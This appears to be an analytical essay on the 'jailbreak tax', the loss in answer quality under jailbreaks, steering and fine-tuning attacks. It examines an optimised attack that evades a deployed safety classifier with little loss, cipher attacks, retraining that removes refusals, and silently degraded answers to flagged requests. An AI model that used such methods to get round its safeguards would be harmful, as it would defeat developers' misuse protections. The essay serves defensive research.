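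Researchers can also steer only the tokens that need it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. Their uniform method added the same vector to every token's activation. Two selective methods first checked which side of a boundary each activation was on and left it alone if it was already on the honest or compassionate side.

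All three methods restored most of the intended behaviour. At the settings that worked best, the uniform method lowered scores on three tests of general ability. The gentler selective method, which pushes each activation in proportion to how far it is on the wrong side of a boundary, preserved ability best. The other selective method, which moves every activation on the wrong side to a fixed target, preserved ability in most cases. It lowered ability when steering Llama towards honesty, because many activations for ordinary questions fell near or below the boundary and the method pushed them unnecessarily.

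The method that preserved more of the model's ability had less effect. On a separate honesty test, it raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 75.5%, while moving activations to a fixed target raised it to 81.2%. Selective steering reduced the tradeoff, but choosing between the two methods still meant giving up some ability or some effect.

The ability tests also favor selective steering because they use ordinary questions, which a selective method largely leaves alone. A good score shows that the model works when it isn't being steered, but the quality of the answer on the steered tokens matters most for a jailbreak. The steered answers remained fluent, with coherence scores of about 87 to 95, but a fluent answer to a difficult technical question can still be wrong.

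None of these methods has removed the tradeoff, but they let a user get more of the intended effect for the same loss of quality. This is still a serious problem for the frontier reading, because the frontier has moved each time someone has found a better way to push, and the random-push premise does not cover pushes chosen to avoid damage. Wolf and colleagues themselves expect retraining the weights to fall outside the premise more easily than steering does.

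### What a prompt does to activations

A jailbreak prompt also changes a model's activations, but the model computes those changes from the text, so they can differ between tokens and layers, whereas steering adds the same vector at every token. The theorems about steering therefore set no limit on prompts. For ordinary behaviours, prompts seem to have an advantage. Bas and Novak got much more coherent text by asking for a persona than by steering towards it. For imitations of famous people, the prompted answers also showed the trait more strongly, averaging 89 compared with 51 for steering.

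An attacker who uses a prompt has less direct control than one who steers the model, because steering can use any vector, while a prompt can produce only activations that some text leads to. Safety training has made many of those activations lead to refusal. Some prompts that avoid refusal may do so by producing unusual activations, which could lower output quality just as strong steering does. Others may produce activations much like those for a harmless question.

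Researchers could tell these cases apart by measuring the activations directly. Luo and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model could flag unusual activations, because it should reconstruct them less accurately. Researchers could try this measure on jailbreaks whose effect on answer quality is already known. It might predict which ones damage answers, which perplexity failed to do. It might also show that the model's activations stay ordinary under the jailbreaks that cause almost no loss in quality. In that case, getting past refusal would not require leaving the manifold, and we could infer little about the best jailbreaks from the damage that strong steering causes.

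## Can an optimised attack avoid the loss?

An optimised attack can avoid most of the loss, at least when a separate safeguard classifier does the blocking and the attacker wants answers to single questions. Zhu and colleagues tested one such attack, which got past Anthropic's deployed classifier at least 92% of the time and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. Other optimised attacks have often produced useless answers. The difference seems to depend more on what the search measures and changes than on how hard the attacker searches.

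### What the search measures

An automated search needs a way to score each attempt. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out a common formal definition. A function called JB takes a model's response and returns 1 if the response is objectionable and 0 if it isn't. The attacker's problem is to find a prompt P for which:

JB(response to P) = 1

Any prompt that meets this condition is a solution. A correct, detailed answer counts the same as a vague or wrong one, provided both are objectionable. The definition ignores quality, so a solution may produce a good answer or a bad one.

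Choosing an attack for strength alone does no extra harm to output quality if strong attacks are no more damaging than weak ones. Suppose the chosen attack is three standard deviations stronger than the average candidate, and ρ is the correlation between strength and lost accuracy among the candidates. If the relationship is roughly linear, the expected loss is 3ρ standard deviations above average. Searching longer for a stronger attack therefore doesn't change the expected loss if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 0.5, the expected loss is already 1.5 standard deviations above average and would probably grow with a longer search. Some searches may well have a positive ρ, because text that confuses a model can stop it from recognizing a forbidden request and also from answering it properly.

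Many searches use an even looser measure, which is whether the model begins its response with a compliant phrase. *AdvPrefix* (2024) points out that incomplete and unfaithful answers can begin with the same phrase. A search can therefore succeed by this measure without finding anything useful, which the paper calls "objective hacking". Ideally, the search would raise the total probability of all responses that meet the attacker's full standard, but there are far too many of them to compute that total.

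*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) checked the answers produced by several earlier optimised attacks and kept only those with real content. Depending on the attack, between 26% and 54% of the prompts led to such an answer. Many of the other answers were repetitive, nearly empty or incoherent. These figures have no baseline, and one of the models tested was very small and might write badly even without an attack. Still, the attacks' nominal success rates clearly overstated how often an attacker would get an answer with real content.

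An attacker can avoid this problem by rewarding quality directly, as OpenAI probably did in its search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other way is to keep the question unchanged and alter only the text around it. The attacker then doesn't need to measure quality during the search, as long as the model can still find the question and isn't distracted by that text.

### Attacking the model and attacking its classifier

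An attack on a model's refusal acts on the same network that writes the answer. If the attack disrupts how the network processes the request's meaning, the answer will suffer. If it affects only the decision to refuse, the answer could be as good as usual. A search that measures only whether the model refuses scores both kinds of attack equally.

A separate safeguard classifier is trained differently from the answering model and is often a different size. The newest system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, uses a retrained version of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check suspicious exchanges between users and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. A passage that misleads the smaller model could be irrelevant clutter to the larger one.

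This also helps explain why attackers tend to lose output quality when they use ciphers to get past a classifier. A cipher hides the request from the classifier by making it hard to read, but the answering model has to read it too. If the classifier also checks the output, the attacker may need the answer enciphered as well, and models reason poorly in cipher. A classifier can also learn to block text that looks like a cipher without decoding it, as Anthropic's input classifiers do. An attack that misleads the classifier about a plainly written exchange avoids these difficulties.

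The two networks are not always fully separate. When Anthropic's newest system scores a suspicious exchange, it gives slightly more than half the weight to a check on the answering model's activations. An attack on that system may therefore have to change the answering model's internal state, at least in the directions that the check measures. Whether this would damage the answers depends on how much those directions matter for the task.

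### Past the classifier with little loss

Anthropic's researchers had expected someone to find attacks that evade classifiers with less loss of quality. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported that two attacks on an earlier system caused large but very different losses, and the researchers took the difference as a sign that attackers could probably reduce the loss.

Zhu and colleagues then tested an optimised attack on Anthropic's deployed classifiers, alongside the other jailbreaks in their collection. They ran the search against the classifiers and measured the results on the three models those classifiers protect, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They used their 25 harmful biology prompts to measure evasion and their five sets of harmless questions to measure the loss.

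| Attack | Evasion of the classifier | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised attack on the classifier | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| Closest rival, which uses a misleading frame | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most other jailbreaks | Near zero | Varies widely |

Only the optimised attack combined high evasion with a low loss on all three models. It reduced accuracy by only 2% with Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort, the most capable configuration. It therefore resembles attack E, which flattened the frontier in the earlier invented example. An attacker who can use it has no reason to accept the loss of a complex cipher.

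The bottom row of the table shows that many jailbreaks damaged the answers and still failed to evade the classifier, so losing quality didn't make them stronger. If attacks had to give up quality to evade the classifier, those that gave up more should have tended to evade it more.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the optimised attack changes the classifier's behaviour without altering the question, so the answering model can ignore the added text and respond directly. They did not test this explanation, though it fits the results. Researchers could test it by replacing the added text with random text of the same length and measuring the loss again. If the loss stayed the same, whatever misleads the classifier would have no special effect on the answering model.

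The evasion rates are imprecise because they are based on only 25 prompts. A rate of 92% means that 23 exchanges got through, and the attack's true evasion rate on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 99%. That range is still far above the rates for most of the other jailbreaks.

A more serious limitation is that the evasion rate counts every exchange the classifier doesn't block, which could include some in which the model itself refused. The quality loss was measured on questions that the models would answer anyway. The experiment therefore shows that an attack can get past a separate classifier and leave the model able to answer well, but not how much quality an attacker would lose by also overcoming the model's own refusal.

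### Do stronger variants do more damage?

The search produced 135 variants of the attack in a single run. In the main tests, Zhu and colleagues picked one at random for each question to avoid relying on a single variant. But most were weak, so the high evasion rates presumably depend on the few strongest. If the loss figures are averages over the variants, they might understate the damage from the effective ones.

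The researchers checked whether stronger variants reduced accuracy more. The classifier scores each variant from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning stronger attacks. The researchers grouped the variants by score and measured Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, under each group.

| Classifier score | Number of variants |
|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 (weakest) | 83 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 31 |
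| 0.7 to 0.8 | 15 |
| Below 0.7 (strongest) | 6 |

The loss was about the same in every group. Across individual variants, the correlation between classifier score and loss was −0.07 (*p* = 0.43). The negative sign means stronger variants did slightly more damage, but a correlation this small could easily arise by chance. Even if it were real, the expected loss for a variant three standard deviations stronger than average would be only about 0.2 standard deviations above average.

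With 135 variants, the data are compatible with a true correlation between about −0.24 and 0.10, and so with a weak tendency for stronger variants to do more damage, but not a strong one.

The accuracy figures for the weak variants are noisy, which complicates this conclusion because noise pulls a correlation towards zero. Each group answered the same total number of questions, so each of the 83 weakest variants answered, on average, only about a fourteenth as many as each of the six strongest. To check whether the uneven groups had distorted the result, the researchers repeatedly took six variants from each group and recalculated the correlation. Over 20 repetitions, it averaged −0.01 and ranged from −0.42 to 0.37. One of the 20 correlations was statistically significant, which is what chance alone would produce on average. The comparison between groups is less vulnerable to noise because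 it pools the answers from many variants.

All the variants come from one run of the search and may closely resemble each other. Another run might find a different kind of text that is both stronger and more distracting. The test also covers only one model and one set of questions, GPQA Diamond. That set is a fairly demanding choice, since jailbreaks in general hurt performance more on it than on tests of recall.

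In this run, answer quality didn't fall as the search pushed the classifier's score lower, at least over the range of scores the search reached. This is evidence against the hope defenders might have that stronger attacks will damage the answers even if weak ones don't. No comparable test exists for attacks on a model's own refusal. Researchers could run one by saving the intermediate results of a search against refusal and measuring the model's accuracy under each.

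### When optimisation does not help

Optimised rewording was among the most damaging kinds of attack that Nikolić and colleagues tested in 2025, even when they told the language model doing the rewording to leave the question intact. An automated search is therefore not enough to preserve quality. Such an instruction protects the question less than a search that cannot change it.

The low-loss attack on classifiers did not reward output quality either, as its search aimed only at evasion. It probably preserved quality anyway because the question stayed readable and the search targeted a different network from the one that had to answer. The same objective may reduce quality much more when the search targets the answering model's own refusal. This would explain why earlier optimised attacks on refusal so often led to empty or incoherent responses, but the studies used different models and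 measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The low-loss attack also did much worse in Anthropic's preliminary test of agents. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a clash between the attack and the task instructions. They expect a real attacker would adapt the attack for agents, but nobody has reported repeating the test with an adapted version, so the finding of less than 5% loss applies only to single questions for now. OpenAI's near-lossless jailbreak on long cybersecurity tasks suggests that adaptation can succeed, although OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that block responses. No published experiment has shown an attack evading an active classifier on a long agent task with little loss of quality.

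### Retraining the weights

An attacker who can retrain a model has more freedom than one limited to prompts, because retraining can change the weights directly and reward correct answers. This makes retraining a useful limiting case, and the loss there is small. Nikolić and colleagues found that retraining a refusing model to answer again largely preserved its accuracy, and they concluded that the jailbreak tax is "not necessarily inherent" in that setting.

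Retraining can also get past a separate classifier. In *Trojan-Speak* (2026), a retrained version of Claude Haiku 4.5 evaded Anthropic's classifiers while scoring close to its baseline on GPQA Diamond. The average prompt jailbreak in the study by Zhu and colleagues reduced the same model's accuracy on that test by more than a third.

These results suggest that a model's ability to answer survives safety training, although retraining might also reteach some of it. They don't show that a prompt can elicit that ability. A prompt can't change the weights, and there may be no input that leads the model to a good answer on a forbidden subject.

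If a model learned to refuse questions about lock-picking in every language, code and fictional setting it understands, attacking it with prompts would involve a severe tradeoff. Any disguise heavy enough to prevent a refusal would also stop the model from understanding the question well enough to answer it. Retraining could still remove the refusals with no loss of output quality, because the model's knowledge of locks would be intact.

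*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) treats retraining as a separate class of attack for a related reason. Even if developers stopped every prompt jailbreak, models that customers can fine-tune would remain vulnerable. The paper calls prompt jailbreaks that preserve ability "uncommon", citing Souly and colleagues and Nikolić and colleagues, but an attacker needs only one. The paper describes both studies as evidence of a consistent tradeoff between willingness and ability. That overstates the evidence, because Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced the model's accuracy.

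The difference between prompts and retraining matters little in practice for models whose weights are public. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, notes in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that attackers who can change the weights can remove any guardrails. These attackers don't need to find a prompt that preserves quality.

### The price of the search

If low-loss attacks exist but are rare, a tradeoff remains because the attacker must search longer to preserve quality. For example, if one candidate in 1,000 reliably gets past the safeguards, and one in ten of those also preserves the model's accuracy, a search for strength alone tests 1,000 candidates on average and has a 10% chance of ending with an accurate attack. A search for both properties tests 10,000 on average. Preserving accuracy therefore takes ten times as much searching, plus the work of checking the answers.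 If no candidate had both properties, searching longer would not help, and the loss of quality would be inherent.

The 135-variant test suggests that the multiplier may be close to one for attacks on a separate classifier. If strong variants preserve accuracy as well as weak ones do, an attacker who finds a strong variant doesn't need to search further for quality. The multiplier is unknown for attacks on the model's own refusal. OpenAI's search used more than 700,000 GPU hours, but we can't tell from that how many an attacker would need.

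*Constitutional Classifiers++* comes closest to measuring how much effort it takes to get good answers, because its testers' answers had to meet a quality standard. On each of eight target questions, an answer had to satisfy at least half as many items on a marking scheme as an answer from a model without safeguards.

- Against the earliest system, testers found four jailbreaks that met the standard on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each.
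- Against a later design, they found one, after 100 hours.
- Against the newest system, they found none in an estimated 1,736 hours. Their best attack took 30 hours to find and met the standard on more than five questions, but not on all eight.

The times for individual jailbreaks understate how long an attacker should expect to take, because they leave out the hours of everyone who found nothing. They also rest on very few successes. Human testers may not be the relevant comparison either. Experts working outside the testing programme found jailbreaks that worked on all the questions against an intermediate design, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

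The standard of half the detail also allows a large loss of quality, and the marking scheme measures detail more than correctness. To learn how much harder an attack becomes as the required quality rises, the testers would have to repeat the exercise against the same system with higher standards, such as 75% and 95%.

Other estimates measure the money or time needed to find a working jailbreak, without separating attack strength from output quality. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000, so the true cost may be higher. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak cost $24 in the cheapest subject tested. The UK institute, AISI, reports a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. Davies explains that the first model took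 only about ten minutes because the testers already knew a public attack that worked. Part of the increase therefore comes from having to invent an attack for the second model instead of reusing one.

The effort these attacks take depends heavily on what developers choose to defend. Davies reports that, on the same model, his team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes improvements mainly to developers' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. A 30-fold difference between subjects within one model would be surprising if the effort came from something inherent in jailbreaking a language model.

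Search effort also differs from lost quality because an attacker can reuse a successful universal jailbreak until the developer blocks it, while a loss of quality affects every answer. A $14,000 search would cost $1,400 per question for ten questions but $14 per question for a thousand, and people who received the attack from someone else would pay almost nothing. A severity rating proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, partly reflects this difference. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating treats ease of deployment separately from the capability that an attacker gains.

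However, AISI reports that while the optimised attack on classifiers is hard to stop in any single exchange, the search for it triggers many flags. A provider that examines traffic in batches could therefore catch the attacker before the search produces an attack worth reusing.

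## Can defenders rely on the loss, or create it?

Defenders can't safely assume that a jailbreak will spoil the model's answers. They can weaken answers deliberately, but this mostly affects requests that their safeguards have already caught. Developers now publish arguments that their models are safe to release, and at least one has cited the expected loss of quality as evidence.

### Lost quality in a safety case

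A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A simple safety case about misuse multiplies two factors:

risk = access × value of the answers

Access is the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, and value is how much the model's answers then help the attacker. Assuming that there is a jailbreak tax lowers the estimate of value.

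In an invented example, an attacker has a 10% chance of getting access to a model that answers 90% of the relevant questions correctly when nothing blocks it.

| Assumed loss | Accuracy under attack | Access × accuracy | Access × chance of ten correct answers in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 60% | 6.0% | 0.06% |
| 8% | 83% | 8.3% | 1.5% |
| None | 90% | 9.0% | 3.5% |

If each correct answer helps the attacker on its own, changing the assumed loss from 33% to 8% raises the estimate by 37%. The developer could offset this by cutting access from 10% to 7.3%. If the attacker needs ten correct answers in a row, the estimate rises about 24-fold, and access would have to fall to about 0.4%. An attacker who can spot and fix some of the errors would gain less from the smaller loss, so 24-fold is probably too high for most real projects.

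The two assumed losses are roughly the averages that Zhu and colleagues measured for the weakest and strongest Claude configurations. A developer who applied the older figure to a newer model would also overlook the newer model's higher baseline accuracy. Average accuracy under attack across the five tests was 41% for the weakest configuration and 76% for the strongest. The higher baseline and the smaller relative loss contributed about equally to that difference.

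The multiplication can also give the wrong answer if it applies the discount to people who don't need a jailbreak. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists several other routes to the model's help, including stolen weights and the accounts of customers the company has exempted from its classifiers. The company's next report, in August, disclosed another gap, which lasted eleven months according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone using any of these routes can ask directly, so the jailbreak tax is zero.

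A developer can also count the loss in output quality twice. Anthropic pays outside testers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and it checks how informative the answers are before accepting an attack as successful. If a safety case estimates attackers' access from the number of successful entries, it already excludes attacks that produce useless answers. A further discount for poor quality would be justified only for any loss that remains in the successful entries.

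### When a discount might be justified

Zhu and colleagues recommend that risk assessments give no credit for lost quality unless someone has tested the specific combination of model, jailbreak and task. But tests can cover only known attacks, while a safety case has to hold for as long as the model is in use. Any credit should also be based on the attack that gets past the safeguards with the least loss of quality, because an attacker has no reason to choose an average one.

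Weaker models lose more, which is one argument for keeping some discount, but their safety cases seldom need it. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 had the largest average losses in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. In February, Anthropic kept both under its lighter protections because it judged that they would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access.

The loss could matter more for less catastrophic misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. These include models with large measured losses, but also Opus models that lost little.

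The argument for relying on the loss is stronger for long tasks. Anthropic expects a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so even a modest loss on each answer could add up. But the evidence on agents is mixed. Anthropic's preliminary test found an average loss of 40%, while OpenAI's jailbreak caused almost none. Anthropic also acknowledges that an attacker might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

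Unskilled attackers who can only copy attacks from the internet may also have to settle for ones that work on few questions or damage the answers. In February, Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak that had worked against its upgraded classifiers since May 2025.

Automation could weaken this argument. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes an automated system that the company compared with its paid human testers on eight questions and three generations of biology classifiers. In all 24 combinations, the system matched or beat the best human entry, and it took 24 to 48 hours, while the human programme had taken weeks to months. If attackers built something similar, the quality of their attacks would depend less on their own skill.

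### Do severity ratings consider quality?

Anthropic has judged jailbreaks partly by output quality since at least May 2025, when it wrote in its safeguards report that the most worrying ones extract "detailed, accurate, and comprehensive information" on most questions in a subject. The February 2026 report similarly gives priority to jailbreaks that work across many questions and preserve the specificity, detail, helpfulness and correctness of the answers. Anthropic also considers how well a jailbreak preserves the model's ability when deciding how to respond.

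The February report goes further and counts the loss as a reason to expect less harm. Anthropic had earlier predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It expected the risk to fall further because such jailbreaks would probably damage the answers at least somewhat. It didn't estimate by how much the risk would fall, and it based its view of the damage on what it called limited testing.

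Anthropic's argument about public jailbreaks relies mainly on their rarity, so it would be only slightly weaker without the loss in quality. The loss matters more to its argument about attackers who develop a jailbreak privately, which relies partly on the finding that most of the universal jailbreaks its testers found seemed to damage the model's abilities significantly. But a capable private attacker is the person most likely to run an automated search, and the optimised attack that Zhu and colleagues tested caused almost no loss on single questions.

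The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report's discussion of classifiers mostly repeats earlier reports and still concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic also proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks in the summer of 2026, calling it an early draft. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and adds up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond their existing tools?
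- On how many kinds of task does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker obtain it?

Output quality affects the score on the first question, which falls if only some of the outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out. A jailbreak that scores zero on this question gets a severity of zero, whatever its other scores.

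This differs from measuring a jailbreak tax because it compares the jailbroken model with other available tools instead of the model's own baseline. A jailbreak that destroys a third of a very capable model's accuracy could still score high if what remains is beyond anything else the attacker could use, while one that causes no loss could score zero because free software does the same job. For example, Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The result would have been severe then but would add nothing today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

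Poor quality also has a limited effect on the final rating. Unless the first score is zero, a jailbreak with unreliable output can make up points if it is broad or easy to obtain. Reviewers may raise the total but not lower it, and one very dangerous output can justify raising it even if the technique is unreliable. This approach seems sensible for software flaws, because an attacker can often test whether an exploit works and needs only one that does. It would be less suitable for biology, where a non-expert may have no safe or cheap way to find the errors.

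CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) doesn't list output quality as a criterion. CNAS wrote it after US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then withdrew it from public use. Anthropic described the jailbreak as potentially narrow, while the administration stressed the credibility of the partner that reported it.

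CNAS recommends that the government judge jailbreaks by how many requests they work on, whether they work in long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the released material is, and how many people could use them. The third criterion would cover output quality if officials counted wrong instructions as harmless. But an official could judge danger by the answer's subject alone, and would then rate a confident, useless answer about a weapon as highly as a correct one. CNAS also wants government agencies to reproduce each reported attack and try it on other models. The agencies could measure accuracy on harmless questions at the same time with little extra work.

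### Leaving only elaborate disguises

Longer jailbreaks tend to degrade a model's answers more. The link was particularly strong on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, where the rank correlation between added tokens and relative loss was 0.85. A defender might therefore try to block the short jailbreaks first. If only the longest ones still worked, attackers would have to accept worse answers.

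Anthropic's classifiers already impose some of this loss, since most of the attacks that often evaded them also damaged the answers. But a defender can impose only as much loss as the best attack that still works causes, so blocking 27 of 28 attacks achieves little if the remaining one is the optimised attack, which causes almost no loss in answer quality.

This strategy also becomes less reliable as the developer's models improve. A cipher that spoils one model's answers may cause no loss in its successor, so the developer would have to measure the loss again with every release. If a classifier can recognize an elaborate disguise, blocking it is better than allowing it and hoping the answer is poor. The lost quality is useful when a defence is incomplete, but there seems to be little reason to design a defence around it.

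### Weakening suspicious answers

A developer can also lower output quality directly when a request looks suspicious. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. They also rerouted suspected distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's output. Anthropic told users whenever a switch happened.

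A fourth safeguard, a silent one, applied to work on frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness through methods that could include changing the prompt, steering, or training a small number of extra weights. This was not mainly a defence against jailbreaks, because Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might have weaker safeguards.

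The same article suggests a security reason for keeping such a safeguard silent. Automated searches rely on detecting which attempts failed, and a visible block reveals this. A slightly worse answer is much harder to score. A determined attacker could still compare answers with another model's or test the code, but these checks would make each attempt slower and more expensive. The article also raises the question of why Anthropic didn't use silence for the seemingly more dangerous subjects if it helps.

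Silent weakening would work best against people who can't check the answers, including the non-experts in Anthropic's biological threat model. But it affects only requests that the classifier flags. An attack that evades the classifier still gets a full-quality answer, so weakening doesn't make successful jailbreaks any worse. It replaces a refusal with a poor answer, which may mislead an attacker whose attempt has failed or slow their search for one that works.

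Critics objected to both the restriction and its secrecy. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that users can't report a mistaken restriction they don't know about. The developer then loses the complaints that would help it improve the classifier, and researchers whose work is close to what is restricted can't trust any answer.

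Within about a day, Anthropic apologized, said it had made the wrong tradeoff and promised to make the safeguard visible. According to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, the restriction stayed, but users would now be told when Fable 5 refused a request or a less capable model took over. Anthropic warned that legitimate requests might trigger the safeguard more often while the company refined the classifiers.

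One user who commented on the silent-safeguards article had already received such a notice while checking the math in a machine learning paper. The weaker model's work was so good that the user wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told. That is good for legitimate users, but it also suggests that handing a request to a slightly weaker model may not deny an attacker much.

Another defence lowers the value of output without identifying suspicious users. To hinder distillation, Anthropic has a small model paraphrase some of the working text that Fable 5 produces between tool uses. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, describes how Anthropic tested this and a related measure by training models on the resulting transcripts. It says the benefit of copying fell clearly for coding and cybersecurity, with mixed results for biology. Anthropic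 called the measures "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

To the extent that this works, it's because a copier wants the detailed working while most users want the finished result. A jailbreaker also wants the finished result, so a developer can't make it less useful to jailbreakers without making it less useful to everyone who gets the same treatment.

### The cost to legitimate users

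Anthropic estimated that the silent safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Even such a small share of total traffic can be a large part of an organization's work. If those organizations used Claude as much as the average customer, roughly 30% of their requests would be affected, though the true share may be much lower because they are probably heavier users.

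The visible safeguards affected far more people. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knowingly launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results. After an update in August, about 85% fewer biology requests were sent to a weaker model. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, so biologists and drug developers couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their work. In cybersecurity, Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and it set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

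Users whose requests went to Opus 4.8 at launch could get much worse answers. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn told Fortune that Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8 and other leading models. The average jailbreak lowered Opus 4.6's score by about 7 points at maximum thinking effort. The figures come from different tests, but they suggest that the safeguard could reduce answer quality more for an honest biologist than a typical jailbreak that got past it would for an attacker.

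Anthropic gives vetted professionals access with fewer restrictions to spare them the loss of quality. By February, one life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users from the classifiers on earlier models. But an attacker who stole an exempt account would get the model's best answers without a jailbreak.
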